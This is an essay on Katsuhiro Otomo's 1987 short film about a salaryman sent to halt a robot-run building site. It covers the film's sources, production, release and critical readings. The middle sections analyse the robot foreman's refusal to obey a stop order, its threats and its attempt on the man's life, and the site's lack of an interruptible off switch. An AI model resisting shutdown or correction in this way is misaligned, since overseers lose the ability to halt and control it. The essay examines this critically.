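# Katsuhiro Otomo's "Construction Cancellation Order", a film about robots that will not stop building

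## The film, the story behind it and its release

*Construction Cancellation Order* is a Japanese animated film of about twenty minutes, written and directed by Katsuhiro Otomo. In it, a company sends an employee, Tsutomu Sugioka, into a tropical swamp to halt a city-sized building project. Robots do all the work on the site, and their foreman treats any halt as a threat to the schedule.

The film is the last and longest part of *Neo Tokyo*, a fifty-minute science-fiction anthology made by the studio Madhouse in the mid-1980s and first shown to the public in 1987. Each of the three parts has its own director. Rintaro's "Labyrinth Labyrinthos" follows a small girl and her cat through a mirror to a circus, where they watch the other two films. Yoshiaki Kawajiri's "Running Man" is about a racing driver who kills competitors by telekinesis.

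The anthology that includes Otomo's film is titled *Meikyū Monogatari*, or "Labyrinth Tales", in Japanese, and its title card reads *Manie-Manie*. Otomo's film is *Kōji Chūshi Meirei*, which English-language releases and reference works translate as either *Construction Cancellation Order* or *The Order to Stop Construction*. The anthology's other title, *Neo Tokyo*, originated in America, and a reviewer for *Variety* pointed out in 1994 that none of the three films has much to do with Tokyo. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Neo Tokyo*, the name was apparently meant to suggest a connection with *Akira*, the 1988 feature that made Otomo internationally famous.

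The running time varies by source. Anime News Network's *The Order to Stop Construction (movie)* lists 18 minutes. A 1995 magazine review, which the animation historian Fred Patten collected for Cartoon Research, lists the three parts at 12 to 23 minutes, which would make Otomo's 23 minutes long. The longer figure fits better with a total of fifty minutes.

### Taku Mayumura and the 1967 story

Otomo took the premise from a 1967 short story by Taku Mayumura (1934–2019), a science-fiction writer from Osaka. According to Jonathan Clements in *1778 Ways To Say “I Love You”*, Mayumura took a degree in economics and then spent what appear to have been six miserable years at a large ceramics firm. He began to publish short stories in *Null*, a magazine run by his fellow author Yasutaka Tsutsui, and by 1965 was writing full time.

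Mayumura's breakthrough was *Expo '87*, a satirical novel published in 1968, a year after the construction story. In it, rival corporations, some allied with ultranationalists and organised crime, fight for building, marketing and tourist contracts for a world's fair twenty years in the future. So the overseas building contract in Otomo's film reflects a subject that occupied Mayumura at the time.

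Mayumura also had a theory of his own fiction, which he called the "literature of the insider". He thought mainstream Japanese fiction looked at society through the eyes of detached observers. He wanted protagonists who belonged to an organisation and felt its demands conflict with their own judgement. Clements notes that Japanese drama had long set duty against feeling. Mayumura moved that conflict into science fiction and gave the leading role to middle managers, and commuters and office workers liked him for it.

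Mayumura developed the idea most fully later, in the Administrator stories, which began to appear in 1971 and filled ten volumes. Their heroes are civil servants whom a distant government posts to colony planets, where they settle disputes and manage disasters with a staff of robots. In *Vanishing Halo* (1979), one of these officials has to evacuate an industrial colony before its sun explodes. Like this official, Sugioka is a recognisable Mayumura figure, an employee alone in a remote place where local conditions make head office's instructions almost impossible to carry out. The 1967 story predates the series by four years, though, so it would be a forerunner at most.

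It is harder to establish how closely the film follows the story. No detailed account of the 1967 text seems to be readily available in Japanese or English. James Beckett (2025), reviewing the anthology for Anime News Network in *Manie Manie*, had no translation of Mayumura's story to check the film against, but suspected that all three directors had treated their sources very freely. The comparison therefore rests on remarks by Otomo. The newsletter Animation Obsessive, whose history of the production draws on Otomo's interviews and essays, quotes him describing "a strange story about going deep into the jungle to stop construction work", and concludes that he stayed fairly true to it. By this account, the journey, the jungle and the stop order come from Mayumura's story, but it is unclear who thought of the robot foreman's character, the political background or the ending.

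Sources also disagree about whether the anthology's other two parts adapt Mayumura. SF Encyclopedia traces all three parts to *Meikyū Monogatari*, a book of linked stories he published in 1986, and Anita Tai (2025), in *Crunchyroll Adds Manie Manie*, reports that every segment adapts one of his stories. Otomo recalled that the other directors drifted away from the author and "I was the only one left adapting fiction." The credits support his account. Chronotomo's *ANIMATION FILM MANIE-MANIE MEIKYU MONOGATARI (MANIE-MANIE 迷宮物語)* (1987), part of an online chronology of Otomo's career, transcribes them, and they name Mayumura for the original story of Otomo's film but not for the other two. The dates also count against the 1986 book as a common source, since Madhouse finished the anthology in 1985, although single stories could have appeared in magazines earlier. Most likely, the project started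 as a Mayumura film and kept his name after two of its three directors moved away from his stories.

### Making the film

The project began with Haruki Kadokawa, a Japanese publishing magnate who also invested in films. In its article on Rintaro's segment, Animation Obsessive reports that Kadokawa wanted a film based on Mayumura's stories and that the idea was passed to Madhouse, where Rintaro took charge as producer and turned it into an anthology. Otomo was by then a celebrated manga author, and his long serial *Akira* was under way. His only experience in animation was designing the characters for Rintaro's feature *Harmagedon* (1983). He had visited the studio during that production, watched the staff work and wondered whether he could do it himself.

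In 1984 the head of Madhouse asked Otomo to direct a segment. Rintaro was in favour, having seen *Give Me a Gun, Give Me Freedom* (1982), a live-action film that Otomo had paid for and shot himself. Otomo thought he could manage fifteen minutes, which largely decided the choice of story. "The Order to Stop Construction" was short and, as Otomo put it, not complicated, with one man travelling to one place to do one thing. This simplicity suited a beginner and left room on screen for the machinery.

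Otomo's first obstacle was the storyboard, the sequence of sketches that sets out every shot before animation begins. Madhouse asked him for one, and he had never drawn one. He wanted to model his on the work of Hayao Miyazaki, later of Studio Ghibli, particularly "Thieves Love the Peace", a 1980 episode of *Lupin the 3rd* that Miyazaki had directed. But Miyazaki had made it at another studio, and Otomo did not think he could ask a competitor for its storyboards. Instead, he watched the episode repeatedly on videotape to work out how many shots it used, how Miyazaki framed them and where he cut.

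The episode's economy impressed Otomo. It has a very large number of shots, but he found none unnecessary, so the action stays easy to follow however elaborate it becomes. He also admired the layouts, the drawings that set figures in a space. Low-budget television animation tended to show characters from the chest up against a bare ceiling, whereas Miyazaki's rooms and streets looked like places a person could walk through. Animation Obsessive finds both lessons in *Construction Cancellation Order*, along with more direct borrowings, as several shots, especially of the robots, echo shots in the episode. It matters a good deal to this film that the site feels solid and three-dimensional, because the site is most of what Sugioka has to contend with.

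Rintaro surrounded the novice Otomo with experienced people from *Harmagedon*. Takashi Nakamura directed the animation, and he and Koji Morimoto did most of the key animation, the drawings that define a movement before assistants fill in the frames between them. The credits list only two other key animators, Kunihiko Sakurai and Otomo himself. Four is very few for a film with so much moving machinery, and Morimoto later recalled tremendous pressure. Nakamura also drew the ambush near the end and worked out the jittery movements of the robot foreman, 444-1. These movements do much to make the foreman seem unstable before it has done anything violent, so that effect is more Nakamura's work than Otomo's.

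Otomo learned to animate as he went along, with guidance from Nakamura, an admirer of Disney, and from books about Disney's methods. His early attempts were all "on ones", with a new drawing for each of the 24 frames in a second. Japanese studios usually hold a drawing for two or three frames, and Otomo's version looked chaotic. He improved, and his animation of Sugioka spitting out a metal nut surprised Morimoto, because Otomo's comics were known for firm, realistic figures, while his animated ones stretched and squashed in the Disney manner.

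The art director, Takamura Mukuo, was responsible for the setting. He had painted for Isao Takahata's *Gauche the Cellist* (1982) and had a reputation as one of the best background artists in the business. Otomo, a specialist in drawing environments, supplied sketches for the painting team. Mukuo experimented with pink skies and left the surfaces rough, so that pencil lines and patches of white paper show in the finished image. The building site is extraordinarily detailed but never looks clean or new. One American reviewer in 1994 singled out the abandoned skyscrapers under jungle growth and the miles of mud that the robots hold back with flimsy steel walls.

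Opinions differ on whether Otomo's inexperience shows. Beckett thought the visuals were slightly more reserved than those of the other two parts and wondered if inexperience was the reason. In 1993, a critic for the *Dayton Daily News* called the film the most elaborately animated of the three, but the weakest as drama.

Otomo worked on the film for about a year, from mid-1984 into 1985. *Akira* was being serialized every other week, so he alternated weeks between the comic and the film. He commuted to Madhouse by bicycle.

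### Shelved, released and overshadowed

Rintaro had intended *Neo Tokyo* for a double bill with *Time Stranger* (1986), another animated film based on a Mayumura book. Kadokawa found the anthology too strange, and it was shelved.

That delay accounts for much of the confusion over dates. Chronotomo gives the most complete sequence, with a premiere at the Tokyo International Fantastic Film Festival in September 1987, a video release on 10 October 1987, and a run in Japanese cinemas from 15 April 1989. Tai's report matches it on the festival and the video. Anime News Network's entry for Otomo's short gives an opening date of 15 April 1986. No other account mentions a showing that year, and the day and month are those of the 1989 cinema release, so the year is probably a mistake. The copyright notice may have contributed to it, as The Fandom Post's *Crunchyroll Adds ‘Manie Manie’* prints the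 line as "1986 Kadokawa Pictures". A 1986 copyright is consistent with a film that was finished but not yet released. For practical purposes, *Construction Cancellation Order* is a work of 1984–85 that nobody outside the industry could see until 1987.

By then Otomo had contributed to a second anthology, *Robot Carnival*, which he joined after *Neo Tokyo* but which came out some months before it. He was also already working on the film of *Akira*, with Nakamura and Morimoto again in leading roles. When *Akira* appeared in 1988, most viewers had no idea that its director had made an animated film before. Animation Obsessive calls the earlier short a "proto-Akira", and there is a good case for it. Otomo learned on the short to storyboard, to animate and to work with the artists he took with him to *Akira*, where he knew enough to correct many shots himself. In the 2000s Toshiyuki Inoue, an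 animator on *Akira*, called the short the starting point of the technique to which the whole industry now aspires. This is generous praise from a colleague, given that few people even in Japan had seen the film.

Carl Macek, co-founder of the American distributor Streamline Pictures, directed the company's English version, with Robert Axelrod as the voice of Sugioka and Jeff Winkless as 444-1. SF Encyclopedia dates it to 1992, but the earliest reviews in Patten's collection appeared in three Los Angeles papers on 23 April 1993, which suggests a cinema opening that week. The *New York Times* reviewed it that July and *Variety* in March 1994. Streamline may well have had its dub ready in 1992, but American audiences seem to have seen the film mainly from 1993 on, in cinemas and then on tape. MTV's *Liquid Television* separately showed an edited version of "Running Man". A later licensee, ADV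 Films, issued the anthology on DVD in 2004, 2008 and 2009, after which it went out of print in English.

In 2025 the French publisher Dybex reissued the anthology as a large boxed set, its first Blu-ray release anywhere, with booklets of storyboards and production material. Chronotomo's *BLU-RAY MANIE-MANIE MEIKYU MONOGATARI (MANIE-MANIE 迷宮物語)* (2025) gives the release date as 5 May, while SpaceDandy (2025), a contributor to the Blu-ray.com forum, had announced it for 25 April. The two storyboards named in that announcement are for Rintaro's and Kawajiri's segments. The disc has French and Dutch subtitles but no English. In June the streaming service Crunchyroll added the anthology in selected regions, with subtitles in English, Latin American Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. Beckett found that this version was in standard definition and lacked the Streamline dub, and hoped enough people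 would watch it to justify a proper remaster. No remastered edition appears to have followed in 2026.

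## What happens at Facility 444 and why the robots keep working

Sugioka's company has a contract to build Facility 444, the city in the swamp, for the Aloana Republic, a fictional tropical country. A single human supervisor oversees the robots. Then a revolution brings down the government that signed the contract, and the new government refuses to honour it, leaving the company without a client for a very expensive project. According to the blog SciFi Musings, the company has also lost contact with the site, and the supervisor has disappeared.

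Sugioka's section chief sends him to close the site. AnimeManga's *Tsutomu Sugioka*, an unsigned character profile with several details that no other account confirms, adds that he is to recover materials and find out what happened to his predecessor. Onderhond's review leaves out the revolution and says the site is being closed because the robots are wasting raw materials. The two explanations are compatible, since without a client nobody will pay for the materials.

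The film begins with the journey. Animetudes' *Before and after Akira* (2020), an essay on Otomo's short films, describes a dreamlike opening that puts the viewer behind Sugioka's eyes. Paneurasianist Weeb's *Visions of Neo Tôkyô*, a blog review of the anthology, notes birds nesting on a traffic signal in the middle of the misty river. The river presumably now covers a road.

At the site Sugioka meets 444-1, the robot foreman, which wears a white hard hat. It twitches, clanks and spews exhaust, and its voice glitches, but it is perfectly polite. According to TV Tropes' summary, 444-1 introduces itself with a speech declaring that chaos will follow if anyone departs from the proper procedures. When Sugioka tells it that the project is over, 444-1 treats this as a threat to the schedule, and the robots keep working.

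Robots operate drills, lifts and cranes in mud, floods and torrential rain until they overheat and explode, and 444-1 makes up for the losses by increasing overtime. The expense infuriates Sugioka, because each robot is worth more than an airliner, according to AnimeManga's *Robot 444-1*, and his company is paying for them. He argues with the foreman for several days. Animetudes notes that 444-1 threatens to kill him every time he mentions the stop order, and he gradually loses his composure.

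Eventually 444-1 locks Sugioka in an office. It keeps bringing him breakfast, but each one is less edible than the one before, and the last is only rusted metal, according to AnimeManga. The metal nut that Sugioka spits out presumably comes from one of these meals. On a chalkboard, Sugioka finds a last letter from the missing supervisor to his wife and son.

The quarrel turns into a fight. 444-1 nearly kills Sugioka and, according to AnimeManga, justifies the attack as necessary to protect the project. Sugioka escapes through the ventilation ducts, then ambushes 444-1 and smashes its head with a pipe. With its last words, 444-1 tells him that its body was only a terminal for a central core that runs the whole site, and that construction will continue.

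Sugioka follows the foreman's power cable towards the source of the robots' energy. Paneurasianist Weeb describes him in the final image as running at the dark outline of the command structure, pipe in hand, while AnimeManga describes him astride a giant cable, swinging the pipe as he goes. He does not know that a counter-revolution has restored the old government, which is honouring the contract again, and the company no longer has a reason to stop the work.

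### Two points on which accounts differ

In most summaries, the supervisor only disappears. Sindelar (2005), in *NEO TOKYO (1987)*, describes him as "gone missing", whereas Paneurasianist Weeb writes that he died. The accounts differ partly because the writers have different points in the story in mind. To head office, the supervisor is an employee who has stopped reporting, but once Sugioka has read the chalkboard, he has good reason to think the man is dead. AnimeManga claims that the message also names 444-1 as the killer. The supervisor was still alive when he wrote it, so he could at most have written that the robot was about to kill him. It seems likely that 444-1 did kill him, but none of these accounts mentions a body.

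Sources also disagree about whether Sugioka succeeds. A 2010 audience review on Rotten Tomatoes says that he shuts down the robots, "against all odds", and only then discovers that the old government wants the project after all. SF Encyclopedia says that he goes off to shut everything down and misses the news. AnimeManga reports visible damage to the core but calls his fate unresolved. Animetudes describes the last shot as foreboding because the city seems to wake from a slumber, which is hard to reconcile with a site that has just lost its power. Most of the evidence suggests that the film ends before the outcome, while Sugioka is still attacking and unaware of the news.

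### Four reasons why a machine may not stop

Goal persistence means continuing to pursue a goal after the people who set it have withdrawn it. It is easy to confuse with more ordinary faults, because a machine that will not stop looks much the same from the outside, whatever the cause.

The robot may keep working because the cancellation order never reached it. It may also have received the order but rejected the sender's authority, as a bank's computer rejects a command from someone without the right password. Or it may be broken and unable to stop. The remedies are a better connection, proper credentials and a repair, none of which changes what the robot is for.

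In goal persistence, the machine has received the order to stop from someone it recognises and all its parts work, but it carries on. The fault lies in its instructions, which set a goal without allowing for anyone to withdraw it.

All four explanations have some basis in the film, and which is right depends on the scene.

When Sugioka arrives, construction has been going on without any orders from outside. This does not yet show goal persistence, because an obedient machine would be working just as hard. The company has decided to stop construction, but as far as anyone at Facility 444 can tell, the contract still stands. AnimeManga, however, claims that 444-1, the robot foreman, killed the supervisor after he tried to halt the work because of the cancellation. If that is right, the foreman had already refused one stop order before Sugioka left Japan. But AnimeManga is a single unsigned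 source, and the other accounts do not say what the supervisor had been doing.

Once Sugioka has spoken to 444-1, it understands enough about the order to threaten him whenever he brings the subject up, so ignorance no longer explains its behaviour. Japan Nakama, a website on Japanese culture, says the robots do not understand the halt because their programming tells them to finish at all costs. In 444-1's case, the failure is narrower: it either does not grasp that the order removes the reason for the schedule or has no way of acting on this. It treats the order as another obstacle to the schedule, like the flooding.

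The ordinary worker robots take their direction from the foreman and the core, and Sugioka argues with the foreman rather than with them. The film does not show whether the robots that burn out on the scaffolding ever received a stop order through a channel they could act on. If they did not, they keep working because they are obeying a superior that will not pass the order on.

Sugioka has a reasonable claim to the robots' obedience because he comes from the company that owns them and carries its instruction to stop work. But Sindelar sums up the plot as Sugioka's discovery that he "can't override the robots' orders to let nothing stop production", and AnimeManga writes that 444-1 disregards his authority.

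444-1 treats Sugioka roughly as one would treat a new manager, explaining the procedures to him and having his breakfast brought in, but it objects to what he tells it to do. No account describes 444-1 asking for his papers, doubting that he works for the company or insisting on hearing from somebody more senior. If AnimeManga is right about the supervisor, 444-1 also ignored a man who had been in charge of it for some time. The head of the company never gives the order in person, so an order from someone of higher rank might have worked. Still, the available evidence suggests that 444-1 accepts Sugioka as a company man but does not accept that a company man can end the project. If nobody can end it, better credentials would not help, and the problem is again goal persistence.

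Breakdown is the most serious rival explanation, because 444-1 is obviously in poor condition. Todd French, in a press review in Cartoon Research's *Streamline Pictures Part 10*, calls the foreman "short-circuiting". Animetudes calls it dysfunctional and says it always seems about to explode. Mikomi's *Manie Manie Meikyu Monogatari*, a short viewer's review, describes a band of malfunctioning robots whose foreman is "literally breaking down in its programming". AnimeManga goes furthest, attributing the killing to a critical malfunction that led 444-1 to reinterpret its main instruction as a duty to eliminate threats to the schedule.

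Other viewers explained the robots' persistence without a malfunction. Terry Lawson of the *Dayton Daily News* wrote that the company, or whoever set up the plant, had programmed the foreman to let nothing stand in the way of production. Onderhond says only that the robots' programming requires them to deliver the plant on time.

Whether a properly working robot with the same instructions would have acted differently depends on which of these versions of the instructions is right, and on which part of 444-1's behaviour is at issue. If the instruction was to let nothing stop production, a new foreman robot would also have refused the order to stop. Even if the instruction was only to finish on time, a properly working robot could not have obeyed Sugioka and met its deadline. It would have needed a further rule that the deadline lapses when the company says so, and there is no sign that anybody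 gave it one.

It is less clear whether a fault caused the violence. A robot ordered to finish on time would not necessarily decide to kill people who interfere. AnimeManga attributes 444-1's decision to a fault, which may be right. But if its programming already told it to remove threats to the project, the attack on Sugioka followed that program. The breakfasts look more like the result of a fault, because serving scrap metal to a prisoner does nothing for the schedule, and a properly working foreman trying to kill him had quicker ways to do it.

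A broken machine also tends to be erratic, but the foreman, 444-1, still seems to be pursuing its goal and gives Sugioka the same answer every time. Even the overtime makes a crude kind of sense, because if half the crew has exploded and the deadline has not moved, the remaining robots have to work longer hours.

The robots' persistence may also have partly caused their breakdown. Mikomi's reviewer noticed that they neglect their own deterioration, and a crew that never stops for repairs in a flooded swamp will deteriorate quickly. The malfunctions probably explain why 444-1 refuses to stop in such a strange and cruel way, and perhaps why it is ready to kill, but they are not needed to explain the refusal itself. Sugioka would have had just as much trouble stopping a 444-1 in good repair, though it would have been more polite and might have built a better city.

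AnimeManga's profile cites both a critical malfunction and the makers' failure to give the foreman safeguards against fixating on its goal. The second explanation is more useful because it draws attention to what the company left out.

### What the site lacks

Facility 444's most obvious omission is a stop command that outranks the schedule. An ordinary factory machine has a red button that cuts the power at any point in its program. Sugioka can only give spoken orders to the foreman, the machine whose schedule they threaten, and it decides how to respond. Facility 444 is not interruptible, meaning that an authorised person cannot halt it in the middle of a task without the machine resisting. Later formal models of shutdown address how to build a machine that is. Destroying the foreman does not help either, because the power and direction come from elsewhere. Sugioka has to follow a cable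 across the site, pipe in hand, to find the nearest thing to an off switch.

The site also has no human on it from the time the supervisor disappears until Sugioka arrives. Because only one person held the post, a single death or disappearance could leave the robots unwatched and the company without news. A larger human staff might not have prevented the trouble. Sugioka is on the site for days, knowing what is going wrong, and changes nothing until he resorts to force. If the supervisor tried to halt the work, he failed too. People on the site can report a problem, which would have helped head office, but they can solve it only if the machines have to obey them.

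A limit on losses would have worked with nobody present. If the company had told 444-1, the foreman, to suspend construction after losing ten robots or using a fixed quantity of steel, it would have stopped work by itself, possibly long before the revolution, without needing to understand politics or trust Sugioka. Judging by its conduct, though, 444-1 does not consider cost at all. Sugioka's complaint about the price of the robots is sensible and would have alarmed any human manager in the firm, but 444-1 dismisses it because the schedule has no entry for money.

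Nothing at Facility 444 checks whether the work still serves its purpose. The construction itself is also poor. Animation Obsessive describes the project as chaos and destruction, and Animetudes remarks that the city is falling apart while the robots are still building it. A foreman that measures its progress against a timetable can be on schedule even if what it builds is a ruin. Checking whether anyone could live or work in the place would have revealed this, and checking whether anyone still wanted it would have revealed the cancelled contract as well.

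That last check is harder to design than the others because the answer can change more than once, and Sugioka himself would have failed it. When the old government returns, his instruction is outdated, and he pursues it as doggedly as the foreman pursued the schedule. However, this isn't goal persistence, because nobody has told him the news. The robots were in the same position before he came up the river.

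## Orders that outlive their reasons, and the film's satire of business

An instruction is outdated when the reason for it has gone but it still binds whoever is carrying it out. Formally withdrawing it makes no difference until that person hears about it. An employee will keep working whether the company forgot to cancel the order or the cancellation is stuck in the post.

*Construction Cancellation Order* has two orders that outlive their reasons, one to build Facility 444 and one to stop. The revolution removes the reason for building, and the counter-revolution later restores it and removes the reason for stopping. By the final scene, the robots are again doing what the company wants, although they have received no new instructions and have not changed. Sugioka, who arrived with the only current orders on the site, is now wrecking his employer's project.

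### Who knows the reason for the stop order

The stop order begins with a change of government and should end with the robots stopping work, but more of the reason for it is lost at each stage in between.

| Link in the chain | The reason for stopping | The order to stop | The old government's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New government | Knows its own reasons | Gives it, or makes it necessary | Loses power |
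| Company | Knows that it has lost its client | Decides on it | Must hear sooner or later |
| Section chief | Presumably knows | Passes it to Sugioka | Presumably hears from the company |
| Sugioka | Presumably knows about the revolution | Carries it to the site | Does not know |
| 444-1 | Shows no grasp of it | Hears it and treats it as a threat | Does not know |
| Worker robots | Show no sign of knowing | May never receive it | Do not know |

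Accounts differ on what the new government does. In SF Encyclopedia and Paneurasianist Weeb, it orders the company to stop, while in other summaries it only refuses to honour the contract. If the company has only lost the contract, it could finish the work and look for another buyer, but it could hardly defy an order from the government of the country it is building in. The difference does not matter to Sugioka, because his section chief gives him an errand and no say in the policy behind it. Since the company has lost contact with the site, he is also unlikely to hear of any change in policy once he gets there.

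The reason for the order is lost entirely between Sugioka and 444-1, the robot foreman. Justin Sevakis (2007), in the Anime News Network column *Buried Treasure*, jokes that "shut down" is not in the robots' vocabulary, but that stopping anybody who threatens the project is. If so, the foreman cannot recognize the order however Sugioka phrases it, and the closest thing it has a rule for is a threat.

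The instruction to build lost its reason at the same point. The old government wanted the place built and the company wanted to be paid, but 444-1 has only a schedule to follow. Viewers disagree about what Facility 444 is for. Onderhond calls it a plant, and Andy Klein of the *Los Angeles Reader* called it a factory. Sevakis thought there were natural resources to mine in the region. So did Marc Elias, whose 1994 review for the magazine *fps* is in Cartoon Research's collection, though he added "as far as we can tell". Their uncertainty is understandable, because only robots are left working on the site and the foreman talks about when the project is due.

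### Sugioka in the robots' position

In 2011 a viewer on IMDb pointed out the irony that the man who comes to stop the robots ends up as single-minded as they are.

1. The company wanted to stop construction because the revolution had cost it the contract.
2. A counter-revolution has brought back the old government, which is honouring the contract.
3. The reason for the stop order has therefore gone.
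4. Sugioka has not heard about the counter-revolution.
5. He is still trying to carry out the stop order, by force.

It follows that Sugioka is carrying out an outdated instruction, as the robots were when he arrived.

The first premise is the most open to doubt. If the real reason for the cancellation was the waste of raw materials, as Onderhond says, the waste would continue even if the client returned, although the bills would be easier to pay. Animetudes goes further than the third premise and says the cancellation order was itself cancelled, which suggests that head office actually withdrew it. No other summary mentions such a decision, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

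It proves less than the viewer's remark suggests, though. Sugioka and 444-1 may be equally unaware of the news and still react to it differently. Sugioka went to Aloana because his section chief told him to, and he would very likely go home if told to, probably even by telegram. 444-1 was told in person to stop, repeatedly, and threatened Sugioka for saying so. The film never shows Sugioka receiving such an order, and by the end he is too angry to read one calmly, but his anger would pass, and 444-1 never gave in.

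Sugioka has also just survived an attempt on his life and knows that the core will carry on without the foreman. Anyone in that situation would have a personal reason to disable the core, and a change of government doesn't remove that reason. He would presumably have fought back just as hard if the company had sent him for some other job. The fifth premise therefore describes his actions correctly but may be wrong about his motive.

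Any sensible employee who saw the state of the site would want to halt such destructive work and talk to the client before spending more, whichever government was in power. In one IMDb reviewer's summary from 2023, the company sends Sugioka to decide whether to cancel construction at all, which would give him a discretion the robots never have. In nearly every other account, he is delivering a decision his superiors had already made.

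These objections don't overturn the conclusion, but they make it much less damning. Sugioka is as badly informed as the robots were, but unlike them, he has reasons for stopping the work that would still apply if he learned the company no longer wanted it stopped. The comparison is more embarrassing for the company, which has now twice had someone in the swamp working hard at a task it no longer wanted done.

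### The machines or the company

Several critics nevertheless see the film chiefly as a warning about dependence on machines. SciFi Musings traces Otomo's concern with over-reliance on technology back to his unfinished early manga *Fireball* (1979). It also repeats the DVD cover's phrase "Bradbury-esque allegory". The closest match in Ray Bradbury's work is probably "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), in which an automated house keeps making breakfast for a family killed in a nuclear war. The blog itself compares the film to *WALL-E* (2008), whose robot hero is still clearing up rubbish long after people have left the Earth. Onderhond also finds a clear message about AI and robotics.

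The company's reliance on a single human supervisor supports this reading. But the owners of Facility 444 are still alive in Japan and presumably agreed to the schedule, whereas nobody in Bradbury's story is left to give the house a new order. The reading also doesn't explain the ending, where the joke about the counter-revolution would work just as well if Sugioka had spent the week arguing with a stubborn human foreman.

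Reviewing the anthology for the *New York Times* in July 1993, Stephen Holden called Otomo's part a political satire that made "nasty points" about big business, corrupt government, overseas development, slave labour and the corporate jargon the robots parrot. The jargon is the easiest to confirm, as it runs from the foreman's opening speech about procedures onwards. The charge of slave labour also fits, since the robots work until they burn out and the survivors then get more overtime. Sevakis remarked that anyone who has worked for a big company, especially in Japan, should be familiar with reasoning with such "get-the-job-done" types. Two of the IMDb reviewers also took the film as a satire on Japanese working habits.

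Corruption is harder to find in the plot. One government honours a contract, another rejects it, and the first comes back. This shows that Aloana is unstable, but no summary mentions a bribe. SF Encyclopedia calls the film satirical "of business and politics", which is a safer reading than corruption.

For Elias, the film suggests what might happen if "faceless corporations" relied on "idiotically loyal machines" to do their dirty work. In this reading, the robots are dangerous because they do their jobs so faithfully. Animation Obsessive is closer to this view than to the technological reading when it calls the construction zone "a deranged byproduct of corporate greed".

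Animetudes gives the most specific political interpretation, arguing that Japanese corporations have become new colonisers, and that this will alienate both foreign and Japanese workers and eventually backfire on the companies themselves. Its main evidence is Sugioka's outfit, which includes khaki shorts and resembles a colonial official's. If the construction site exists to extract resources, that would also support this interpretation. Animetudes thinks the final reversal shows how absurd and fragile the rules of the market are, since one coup can make a city worthless and another can make it valuable again within days.

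The colonial reading depends partly on where Aloana is. According to Animetudes, the marshes evoke South-East Asia, much of which Japan occupied during the Second World War, so the accusation would be pointed there. Paneurasianist Weeb puts the country in South America, where Japan has no comparable history. The Aloanans are also nearly absent. They appear in the summaries as governments that rise and fall, and none of the accounts mentions a local person at the site. Robots do the work that colonial companies forced on local people, so the film can show that exploitation only indirectly. The colonial reading plausibly explains the costume and the contract, but it explains less well who suffers.

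Paneurasianist Weeb reads the film more broadly, as being about the madness of capitalist overproduction and the futility of trying to subdue nature. Nature here includes human nature, with its need for food and water, which explains the inedible breakfasts: the robot foreman runs on a cable and doesn't understand what a prisoner can eat. The mud, the floods and the jungle growing over half-built towers show the futility more directly. SciFi Musings describes nature taking back what technology built, and one IMDb reviewer thought that the machines, which are supposed to hold off the chaos of the jungle, only add to it. Overproduction, in the ordinary sense of making more than anyone will buy, fits Facility 444 exactly only between the two coups. Before and after them the site has a buyer, yet the robots are still wrecking it. The struggle against nature therefore covers more of the film than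 the economics does.

### Conrad, Kubrick and the dissenters

In 1995, Todd French called the film a "pitch-black comic melding" of Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* and Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two years earlier, Bob Glouberman of the *L.A. Village View* had made a similar comparison, to *Apocalypse Now*, Francis Ford Coppola's film that moves Conrad's story to the Vietnam War.

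The comparison with Conrad's novella suggests that the film's target is companies, while the comparison with *2001* suggests that it is machines. In the novella, a trading company sends a man up an African river to find an agent who has slipped out of its control, and Conrad's subject is what such companies do far from home. Sugioka also travels upriver for a company and finds that its representative has gone mad. In *2001*, the computer that runs a spaceship kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, and the survivor has to climb inside it to shut it down. 444-1's attack and Sugioka's march on the core resemble these events. The film's tone comes from neither work, and Klein and Glouberman both found it very funny.

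Terry Lawson of the *Dayton Daily News* found the film a predictable tale in the manner of O. Henry, the American short-story writer famous for his twist endings, and dismissed the whole anthology as "disposable fun". John Powers of *L.A. Weekly* thought that only Rintaro's segment saved the anthology, and Marc Savlov of the *Austin Chronicle* also liked that segment best. But Daniel Kimmel of *Variety* praised Otomo's "tight, coherent story", and Beckett considered it the only segment with a substantial point and called its punchline "simply perfect".

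Lawson was right about the type of story. In O. Henry's best-known story, "The Gift of the Magi", a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Each acts sensibly on information that the other has just made out of date. A viewer who knows the form may well see Otomo's ending coming. But the twist also makes the people who gave the orders look foolish, whereas without it the film would be about a reasonable man and an unreasonable robot.

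For this reason the company is a better candidate than the robots for the film's main target. Most of the satire, including the overtime, the jargon and the reversal, would survive if the robots were an overworked human crew, but little except a dangerous machine would remain if the company were, say, a scientific expedition. Much of what makes the robots ridiculous is office behaviour. They still matter a good deal to the viewing experience, since French's "man vs. machine" conflict fills most of the running time and supplies nearly all the menace.

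Otomo has said less on the subject than his critics. In the 2012 *Katsuhiro Otomo Interview*, Sevakis cited this film and *Roujin Z* (1991), a satire on an ageing country's reliance on technology, and asked Otomo whether he was drawn to satire. Otomo replied that it depended on the basic idea, and that politics sometimes inspired him while at other times he leaned more towards fantasy. He added that not everything in current events makes a good story, and gave the recent Japanese earthquake as an example. He neither accepted nor rejected the label and did not discuss the film, so his answer is compatible with every reading above. The premise was Mayumura's in any case, and as a writer committed to a "literature of the insider" he had his own interest in what companies ask of their staff.

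### "Stink Bomb"

Otomo returned to the obedient employee in "Stink Bomb", a segment of the 1995 anthology *Memories*. He wrote its script but directed a different segment. As Animetudes describes it, the hero works for a pharmaceutical company and sets off for Tokyo because his boss told him to. He is carrying a biological weapon that stuns or kills the people around him, but he never asks what is going on. The Japanese authorities try to stop him, and an American officer gradually takes over the operation, glad to test new equipment.

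The film came out in December 1995, nine months after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. According to Animetudes, Otomo probably did not intend a reference to the attack, and the film's real target is the "worker bee" image of Japanese office workers at the time.

This man's order is not outdated in quite the same way as Sugioka's, since his boss may still want him in Tokyo. But his journey now causes harm, which he ignores just as 444-1 ignores the price of robots. He behaves like this without being programmed to, so "Stink Bomb" is good evidence that Otomo was interested in blind obedience in people as well as in machines. Sugioka is a much more difficult employee who complains, argues with the foreman and loses his temper, but he does far less harm.

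## How far the film's robots resemble real AI systems

No AI researcher or policy writer appears to have discussed *Construction Cancellation Order*, so a comparison between its robots and real systems has no earlier analysis to build on. But the worry about machines that people cannot stop in time is older than Mayumura's story and much older than the film.

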